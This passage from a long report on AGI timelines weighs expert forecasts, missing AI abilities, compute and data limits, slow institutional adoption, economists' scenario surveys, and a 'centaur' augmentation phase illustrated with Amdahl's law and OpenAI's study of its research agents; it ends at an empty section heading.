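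Multiplying by 0.8 to remove the assumption, as before, gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%, halfway between the panel's 50% and 75% points. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in 2057, about seven years after the panel's best-known date of 2050.

This calculation is only approximate, because each number is a median across people and a different person may be in the middle each time. Suppose that there are three panellists:

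| Panellist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median panellist's overall chance is 30%. The results differ because Panellist C thinks AGI will probably come early if it comes at all. The two methods would agree if the panellists who were more confident of AGI always expected it sooner.

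A forecast of what a panel will say can also differ from a forecast of what will happen. Someone could be 90% sure that AGI will exist by 2040 but only 60% sure that most panellists will have accepted it by then. Experts already disagree about whether it has arrived, so agreement could take years. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a related confusion in its first report after the blogger titotal criticised it, according to the discussion of the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose a rapid-progress scenario in 2030, but the report presented their average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario.

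In response to another Wave 8 question, experts gave an average 35% chance that by 2040 AI will have at least as much impact as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. That is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the gap arises because the 35% is a mean, which a few very confident people can raise. But some experts may also expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI, or before most of their colleagues agree that it does.

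The panellists answered about six months before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Forecasters had previously thought large accelerations unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether AI would soon make six years of progress, at the recent rate, in two years. AI forecasting experts gave this threefold speed-up a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. METR's estimate is for a smaller speed-up at a single company, but it should still raise those probabilities.

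It isn't clear how much the panel's forecasts would change if the Institute asked again. Mother Jones reports that some observers who had been more sceptical partly changed their minds in the autumn, while others thought METR's report left out too much. LEAP's panellists had changed their forecasts only slightly in the nine months before Wave 8, even though AI improved a great deal in that time. On a scale of AI's impact by 2040, 74% of those who answered both times stayed within one point of their first forecast. A new survey would probably give a date earlier than 2050, but nothing yet shows that it would give one before 2030.

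### Abilities that AI may still lack

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52% of them thought AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% thought current methods are enough. Yet 66% thought AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have held this view while also thinking that a breakthrough is necessary. The survey is small and its definition of AGI fairly undemanding, but it shows that identifying a missing ability doesn't justify a late date without a reason to think the ability will take a long time to develop.

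**Learning from experience and durable memory.** A new employee becomes more useful over the first year by making mistakes, remembering them and picking up things nobody has written down. Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the developer generally leaves them fixed until the next version. During a job, the model can learn from its context window, the text it can consider at once. It might learn a client's preferences this way, but it loses them when the text is gone unless software has saved them.

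Agents can get around part of this problem by keeping notes, which work well for facts and procedures but poorly for skills that people can't easily put into words, such as knowing when a customer is about to cancel. To teach those skills, a company would have to train the model on its experience without damaging the model's existing abilities. People who expect late dates think this difficulty affects most professional work, because much of what an experienced employee knows is particular to one organisation.

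Kokotajlo replies that frequent retraining and shared experience may be good enough, especially for AI research. A thousand copies of a model can handle more cases in a week than one person does in a career. The growing use of AI inside AI companies partly supports his view. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase as of November 2026. But code comes with written records and automatic tests, so success there doesn't show that AI can learn an unfamiliar job that has neither.

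**Consistency.** AI can solve very hard problems and still fail at easier ones, and a few failures can make it unsuitable for work with many steps. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what people do at work. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. They project that, if the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

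Those rates are less impressive if a job requires many successes in a row. At 97% per task, the chance of completing twenty tasks in a row is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. At 88%, it is 8%. The usual reply is that AI can check its own work or another system's. If checking catches and repairs four-fifths of the failures, the chance of completing all twenty tasks rises from 54% to 89% at the higher rate and from 8% to 62% at the lower one. Checking helps less when the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the system it is checking.

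The projection also refers to work of "minimally sufficient" quality, while LEAP's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile. AI could therefore meet the 2030 projection and still be years from AGI by LEAP's definition. But Mertens and colleagues found that performance improved steadily across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. If AI lacked an ability essential to many of these tasks, a large group of them would probably show little progress. No such group appeared, which is evidence against a major obstacle in short text-based work, though tasks of an hour and a half can't test whether AI learns over months.

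**Judgement where feedback is slow.** Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, but many professional decisions take years to prove right or wrong. Even after those years, a city that has built a hospital in one place won't know how another site would have turned out. Developers can't simply give a model millions of practice runs at decisions like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a milder version of this problem in AI research, where goals are often ambiguous and it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model.

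But slow feedback limits people too. A hospital planner may see the results of only a handful of decisions in a career, so AI could match a planner without perfect judgement. It could study thousands of past decisions and learn from the way good planners reason. It is uncertain whether people learn more efficiently than AI from so few examples. If they do, AI might need the same ability before it could match them, and the AI Futures Project hopes that automated researchers would find it.

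The two sides interpret AI's recent progress differently. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* notes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't do soon. This seriously weakens late forecasts that depend on a list of such tasks. But memory, consistency and the ability to learn from experience determine how well a system does a whole job over months or years, so AI could keep mastering individual tasks while remaining weak in these areas.

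**Physical skill** matters for HLMI, which on its wording includes physical work, but not for LEAP's AGI, which excludes it. Language models learned from an enormous supply of text, but robots have no comparable record of how to handle objects. They can practise in simulation, although simulated cloth, cables and human bodies don't behave exactly like real ones. In January 2026 Hassabis still considered robotics far from human ability.

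*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI needs new training methods that don't depend on practising step by step in real time. It gives a 40% chance that someone will develop them by 2043. A commenter replied that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, so a system that learned as they do would have enough time even if it practised at human speed. Many robots could also practise at once and share the results. The reply is convincing about practice time, but it assumes that AI could learn as people do, which is one of the abilities in dispute.

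### Limits on chips, power and data

The case for arrival before 2030 depends on rapid growth in the resources companies put into AI. If that growth slows before AI reaches human level, the remaining progress could take much longer.

Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as the best model of 2026. If computing power for training grows fourfold a year and software doesn't improve, AI reaches that level in about five years, in 2031. If shortages of chips and electricity cut growth to 1.5 times a year, it takes about 17 years, until 2043. Slower growth in computing power can therefore delay human-level AI from the early 2030s to the 2040s, even if AI lacks no ability that more compute can't provide.

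If software efficiency also doubles every year, effective compute triples each year even at the slower rate, and AI reaches the target in a little over six years. People who expect early arrival think researchers will keep improving software at least that quickly, but people who expect later arrival doubt it, because researchers find better software partly by running experiments that need the same scarce chips.

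The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, an international project that publishes a report every five years, concluded in 2026 that scaling is running into shortages of data and computing power. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) says that developers have responded by putting more effort into reasoning and into the computing power that models use when they answer. The same report calls the past five years' progress unprecedented and predicts equally large surprises in the next five if the pace continues. So far, developers have worked around these shortages quickly enough to keep progress going.

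Data is the hardest of these limits to assess. Developers can't greatly increase the amount of high-quality human writing, but they can have models attempt problems and then train them on the successful solutions. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check which solutions are right. In fields where feedback is slow or ambiguous, data is scarce largely because solutions are hard to score reliably.

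The cost of running AI matters too, although it probably causes a shorter delay. LEAP's definition allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. If a professional costs $60 an hour, the limit is $300, so a system that costs $1,000 an hour is too expensive. If its price halved every year, it would fall below the limit in less than two years. A high running cost could delay AGI by decades only if prices stopped falling.

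### How obstacles combine

Several obstacles together can make a forecast much later than any one of them would, but only if they are largely separate. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* estimates the probability at 0.4% by multiplying the chances of a series of conditions. The product shrinks quickly as conditions are added. If ten conditions each have a 60% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all ten hold is only 0.6%.

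This approach can make people overconfident, because they may underestimate how much one success improves the chances of the next, or overlook ways to succeed without meeting every condition. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* allows for the close relationship between AI progress, running costs and chip production, according to its authors' replies to comments. Its 46% chance of sufficient chip production assumes progress on the other conditions, and would be much lower without that assumption. This answers the objection about related conditions, but the final figure still depends on having listed only conditions that AI must meet.

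The abilities discussed above may be even more closely related. A method that let models learn reliably from experience would also give them a form of durable memory, and might make them more consistent by helping them correct recurring mistakes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of these three problems a 70% chance of being solved by 2035. The chance of solving all three by then is 34% if they are independent, but 70% if one discovery would solve them all. The forecaster's median would fall after 2035 in the first case and before it in the second, even though the estimate for each problem is the same.

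## The case that adoption will take decades whatever the laboratories achieve

Even if laboratories built human-level AI, firms and institutions would still have to put it to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast AI methods improve, because people and organisations change slowly. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They class it with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" because each changed society gradually, through products, habits and institutions.

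### Four stages with different speeds

*AI as Normal Technology* divides technological change into four stages. Invention yields new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as an AI code editor, an example from Narayanan's slides of the same title. Adoption begins when a person or firm decides to use the product. Adaptation is the change in organisations, laws and social norms that lets people make full use of it. AI companies can speed up invention and much of innovation, but adoption and adaptation depend on hospitals, insurers, courts and schools.

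Suppose one forecaster expects human-level AI in 2028 and another expects it in 2038. If institutions then need 30 years to adapt, the transition ends in 2058 or 2068, and on either forecast most of a career begun today takes place before it ends. If they need only two years, the transition ends in 2030 or 2040, and its timing depends almost entirely on when human-level AI is invented.

The two scientists have kept this position as AI has improved. In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, examined software engineering, where AI is unusually capable and regulation is light. They concluded that AI does not cause mass layoffs once it passes some threshold of ability, and they expect most other professions to have more protection. A month later Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said the framework holds unless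 a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. People who forecast the earliest dates expect exactly that kind of discontinuity. But Narayanan also denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. They announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still think that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will.

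### What slows adoption

**Safety.** When a mistake can seriously harm someone, organisations test new systems slowly and prefer systems they understand. Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used simple statistical techniques that are decades old.

They also describe a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

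Safety requirements also slow learning. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because companies could expand practice on real roads only gradually, as safety allowed. The evidence is strongest for this cause of delay, but it applies much less to work in which mistakes do little harm, such as drafting advertisements.

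Much of what employees know is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm, while privacy rules limit how much firms can share. If AI learned on the job as well as a new employee does, this would take months rather than decades. The obstacle is therefore as much a limit on what AI can do as on how fast firms adopt it.

A firm that lets AI make decisions is usually held responsible for its mistakes. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of Cruise, which deployed its self-driving cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious competitor Waymo. Outcomes like this give firms a reason to keep a person in charge of decisions that AI could make alone.

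Liability could eventually encourage adoption rather than slow it. If AI made clearly fewer errors than doctors, patients might sue a hospital for not using it. But a better safety record doesn't end resistance by itself. Kapoor and colleagues note that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

**Reorganisation.** Firms often gain little from adding a new technology to an old process. If AI drafts an insurer's decisions in seconds but each draft waits a week for a manager's signature, customers wait almost as long as before. To get the benefit, the insurer has to decide which cases need a manager's signature, then change jobs, training and performance targets to match. Nobody knows the best arrangement in advance, so firms have to experiment.

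### The precedent of electrification

The main evidence that reorganisation can take decades comes from factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. Narayanan and Kapoor retell the economic historian Paul David's account, in which electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years afterwards.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. According to the software company Cutover, owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, an arrangement engineers called group drive. The factory still worked in much the same way.

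The large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Owners could then build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people, because workers in the new factories had more autonomy. Cutover, a weaker source than David's research, reports that unit drive took thirty years to become standard and that electricity reached 75% of manufacturing power only in 1929, 47 years after Edison's first stations opened.

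AI differs from electric motors in ways that could make the delay much shorter. The owner of a working steam-powered factory had good reason to wait until the building and equipment wore out, but a firm can use AI over the internet without replacing its offices. Unlike a motor, AI can also help a firm reorganise, by documenting how the firm works, writing the software that connects AI to old records and training the staff. If AI does most of this work, the delay should shrink as AI improves, which never happened with motors.

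AI can't do all of that work, however. Managers still have to agree on who will lose authority, negotiate with unions and wait for regulators. Electrification shows that reorganisation can take decades, but not how long it would take if the technology itself did the engineering.

### How far AI had spread by late 2026

A quarter of US business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). UA.News' *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис* (2026) reports a share above 60% in computing and publishing. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, which makes it hard to tell how fast the national share is rising. The older question covered only the use of AI to produce goods and services, and an employment-weighted estimate based on it was 11%, according to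 Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*.

*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 16% of US employees used AI at work daily in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier the figure was 12%, according to The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed*. If it kept rising by four percentage points a year, half of employees would use AI daily by about 2035. New technologies often spread faster in the middle of their adoption than at the start, so this could happen sooner.

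Many companies that use AI have changed little about how they work. In a survey of small firms that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs business programme, 86% used AI, but only 18% of those had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of surveyed companies said AI had affected their operating profit, no more than in its previous survey.

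A survey of about 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia found that 69% of their firms used AI, but 89% of firms reported no effect on productivity from 2023 to 2025, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The average productivity gain was about 0.3%, and the executives expected a gain of 1.4% for the next three years.

This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, since they expect firms to acquire tools quickly and reorganise slowly. But someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 would predict the same, because earlier models couldn't do whole jobs however well a firm reorganised. The executives also answered by January 2026, before most of that year's advances.

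AI's effects on total employment are small so far. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gimbel and colleagues that found the mix of US occupations broadly stable. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI removes about 25,000 jobs a month from US payroll growth by replacing workers and adds about 9,000 by helping them, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The net loss of 16,000 a month is about 190,000 a year, or roughly 0.1% of the approximately 160 million US payroll jobs.

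Young workers show the clearest signs of change. Karger and colleagues report that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark but no strong link to whether a worker's firm had adopted AI, so other causes may explain part of it. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab attribute the gap mainly to reduced hiring and see no mass displacement, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*. Employers had blamed AI for 208,000 announced US job cuts by October 2026, but that count excludes people whom firms never hired.

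Call centres are a harder test for the slow-adoption view, because much of their work is conversation and computer records, which AI handles well. Revelio Labs (2026) reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. At that pace, about 2% a year, the number of jobs would take about 35 years to halve. So far, even this industry is changing slowly, although the fall ended more than a decade of growth and could speed up.

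AI companies' revenue, however, suggests rapid adoption. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). This twelvefold increase weakens one of the arguments in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. *AI as Normal Technology* discounted a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, because light use meant that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Revenue reflects how heavily customers use AI as well as how many use it, and it is growing far faster than the number of users.

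Even so, $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, or about 0.2% of US GDP, and a few kinds of customer, such as software firms, could account for much of it. Quarterly growth slowed to 47% in the latest quarter. If it continued at that rate for two more years, Anthropic's revenue would reach about $1.5 trillion a year, or 5% of today's US GDP. If adoption is going to take decades, revenue growth must fall sharply before then.

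### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked five groups to forecast AI's effects on the US economy: 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave overall forecasts, then forecasts for three scenarios that differ in what AI can do by 2030.

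In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, but firms don't have to be using it yet.

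The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Scenario | Average probability | GDP growth to 2030 | GDP growth to 2050 | Participation in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
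| Overall forecast | – | 2.5% | 2.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |

The growth figures are annual averages over the five years before each date. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the survey's combined group of people from AI companies and policy institutes expected growth of 5.3% and participation of 54.0%. Superforecasters expected 4.0% and 54.6%, and the public expected 4.5% and 57.7%. No group expected growth close to the figure of around 30% a year that some theorists have discussed.

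In 2050, labour force participation is 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, a gap that Karger and colleagues convert into roughly 10 million jobs lost to AI. That would be a serious loss, but most of today's workforce would still have counterparts in work twenty years after AI had surpassed people at most tasks. The economists expected care and service occupations to grow to 57% of the labour force.

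If the economists are right, human-level AI in 2030 would not end most work even by 2050. The reason they gave most often for their forecasts was that adoption would be uneven and delayed, as it was with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of chips and energy, and an ageing population.

But the participants may not have taken the rapid scenario literally. If machines could do most work as cheaply as people, a firm could expand by buying more machines rather than finding more workers. Growth would then depend largely on how fast companies could build computers and robots, and 3.5% would be surprisingly low. Participants who departed from the scenario usually assumed slower progress in robotics than it specified. Karger and colleagues also suspect that the historical data shown on the survey screen pulled the forecasts towards past values.

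The economists were much less certain about the rapid scenario than the medians suggest. Their combined forecasts gave about a 14% chance that participation would fall below 45% by 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

Agreeing about AI's progress would not make economists agree about growth either. In their growth forecasts for 2030, disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 16% of the total variance. Disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for only 0.3%, and most of the rest was each person's own uncertainty. In February 2026, LEAP's economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, twice the figure from the economists in this survey, but forecast similar economic outcomes. The result is less conclusive for the public debate, because the people who expect the most extreme progress may not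 have been in either sample.

### If AI can install itself

People who expect a short transition reply that AI companies can automate their own research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. These companies' staff understand the technology, their managers want it and few regulators interfere. If the companies succeeded, the AI that eventually reached hospitals and insurers would be far better than today's, and might take much less work to integrate.

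They also expect that firms will be able to hire AI as they would a remote worker. Firms already know how to give a new contractor a login, a manual and a supervisor. An AI system that could use the same software as a human claims handler, ask colleagues questions and learn from corrections would avoid much of the nine-year delay in the earlier insurance example. New insurers could also build their operations around AI from the start and take customers from firms that were slow to change.

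This reply is strongest for remote office work, and much weaker where the delay doesn't come from a shortage of skilled labour. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety. A remote worker, however capable, can't find out in a week whether a drug causes harm after two years. It would also remain unclear who is responsible when an AI claims handler wrongly refuses a claim. Governments could choose to shorten some of these delays, and Kapoor and colleagues want research into faster drug testing.

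History is also a weaker guide if AI's early effects differ from its later ones. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that a gradual start would not make AI continuous with past technologies. An assistant that needs constant supervision might spread like earlier software, while a system that needs none could spread much faster. The slow adoption before 2026 is mainly evidence about how supervised assistants spread.

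Some forecasts of adoption fall between a couple of years and several decades. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers over a ten-year transition, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026). A transition of that length would be much quicker than electrification, but most workers would stay in their existing jobs.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

We can't tell from most of the 2026 data whether adoption will be slow or fast, because hardly anyone claims that AI could already replace most workers. New benchmark records won't help either, since Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict slow adoption, also expect rapid progress in the laboratory. The useful measurement is how long firms keep employing people to do a job after they can buy AI that does it alone, reliably and for less than a worker costs.

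The evidence should appear first in call centres and software firms, where regulation is light and AI is already good at much of the work. If call-centre employment halved within three years of such a system going on sale, it would be hard to argue that adoption takes decades outside safety-critical work. If employment were still falling by only 2% a year after five years, the comparison with a remote worker would look wrong. Hiring would be a better measure than layoffs, because firms can shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing mass-layoff notices to disclose AI's role (Willison, 2026), but those notices don't cover unfilled vacancies.

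In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists' overall forecast was that generative AI would assist about 10% of US working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3% in 2024, and that labour productivity would grow by 2.0% a year. In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks, they expected 24% of hours and productivity growth of 3.2%. If both figures were well above the rapid forecasts by 2030, adoption would be faster than these economists expected even in that scenario. If assisted hours rose but productivity growth did not, the pattern would look more like the early decades of electrification, when factories had motors but had not yet reorganised around them.

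## The case that AI will augment people before it replaces them

People who hold this view expect that, before AI can do whole jobs, a person working with AI will outperform either one alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this period a "centaur phase", after the mythical half-human, half-horse creatures, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*. He thinks software engineering is already in this phase and that it may be "very brief". Others think people will work alongside AI for decades.

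The augmentation phase doesn't depend on slow adoption. An insurer could buy every new AI product the day it came out and still need claims handlers, because no product could yet do all of their work.

### How partial automation speeds up a job

AI is much better at some of a job's tasks than at others. A claims handler reads documents, checks policies, calms upset customers and judges whether a story is plausible. If AI takes over the reading and checking, the handler spends more of the day on customers and judgement, and those tasks limit how many claims the handler can settle.

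Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for processes that speed up only in part. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The overall speed-up is 1 divided by the fraction of the old time that the job now takes. Suppose AI makes half the work twelve times faster, the gain Anthropic's staff reported in October. The job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of the old time, so the overall speed-up is about 1.85. If AI makes 90% of the work twelve times faster, the overall speed-up is about 5.7.

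| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 12 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.85 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 10.8 | 100 |
| 100% | 12 | No limit |

As long as AI can't help with half of a job, it can at most double the speed of the whole job, even if it does the other half instantly. For example, if coding is half the work on a project, a programmer who uses AI to write code twelve times faster will finish the project less than twice as fast.

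The formula treats the remaining work as fixed, but people may do it better when they have more time for it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, an example of one bad part ruining the whole.

A hypothetical lawyer divides an eight-hour day equally between reviewing documents and planning strategy. If the quality of each task is proportional to the hours the lawyer spends on it, and the value of the day's work is the product of the two qualities, then setting both qualities at 1 makes the work worth 1 × 1 = 1. Software then takes over the documents at a quality of 0.8, slightly worse than the lawyer. The lawyer spends all eight hours on strategy, which doubles its quality to 2, so the day's work is worth 0.8 ×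 2 = 1.6. If the software did both tasks at 0.8, the work would be worth only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

In this example, adding the lawyer improves the work until the software's strategy is twice as good as the lawyer's used to be, because the lawyer can now spend all day on strategy. In practice the lawyer's advantage would be smaller, because the second four hours on strategy rarely add as much as the first four, and some clients would accept worse advice at a far lower price.

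### What human work is worth near the end of the phase

As AI takes over more of a job, each remaining hour of human work produces more. If AI does its share instantly, a person can do ten hours' worth of work in one hour when AI covers 90% of the job, and a hundred hours' worth when it covers 99%. Human time is therefore most productive just before AI can do the last 1% too and the employer no longer needs the person.

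Amodei now emphasises the encouraging half of this argument. For much of 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He cited the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Similarly, cheaper legal advice could attract so many new clients that lawyers stay busy.

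If each lawyer handles 5.7 times as many cases, clients must bring 5.7 times as many to keep the same number of lawyers working full-time. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which leaves less time for new demand to appear. So augmentation can put some lawyers out of work even when all those still employed work with AI.

The effect on pay depends partly on which tasks AI takes over. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that removing an occupation's simpler tasks raises wages but excludes less expert workers, because the remaining work demands more expertise, while removing the hardest tasks lowers wages but opens the job to less expert workers. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of an accounting clerk whose software does the routine bookkeeping. Fewer people are qualified to handle the unusual cases and clients that remain,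 so wages can rise while employment falls.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the same process across a whole economy. Wages rise at first because automation makes the economy more productive, then fall as machines displace workers, and collapse as the economy approaches full automation. In the paper's most aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years. But if there are always enough harder tasks that machines can't yet do, wages keep rising forever. Rising pay for people who work with AI is consistent with either outcome, so it doesn't show that the augmentation phase will last.

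### How OpenAI's researchers work with AI

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study of its own researchers, estimates how often AI agents complete tasks without human help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a news report on the study.

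| Task | Agents' success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

OpenAI warned that part of its agents' improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The trend could overstate the improvement if researchers have learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail, or understate it if they have started giving agents harder ones.

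An agent that usually fails can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and redoes the task from scratch if the agent failed. At a 46% success rate, the researcher spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. At 23%, the average is 2.8 hours, which saves little time. If checking takes an hour and a half, the researcher loses time at either rate.

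Researchers save more time by running several agents at once. In October, agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, eleven times as much as in May. People still had to supervise that work closely because tasks that looked finished could contain serious mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

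People also supplied nearly all the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the pretraining researchers credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another had the main idea but found it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. But researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

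OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output. People also stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. But researchers needed each other less in the areas where agents did well. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

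In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep its coding agents for three months. If output were proportional to headcount, agents would be making each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). The true gain is probably smaller, because a team that loses 40% of its people keeps all its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. So the same AI that augments a researcher can replace an engineer the researcher might otherwise have asked for help.

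The study fits a centaur phase well, and so does Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR attributes that acceleration mostly to AI, but people still supervised every kind of research task Anthropic measured. The study gives little reason to expect the phase to last, though. Infobae reports that one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Experiments with software developers

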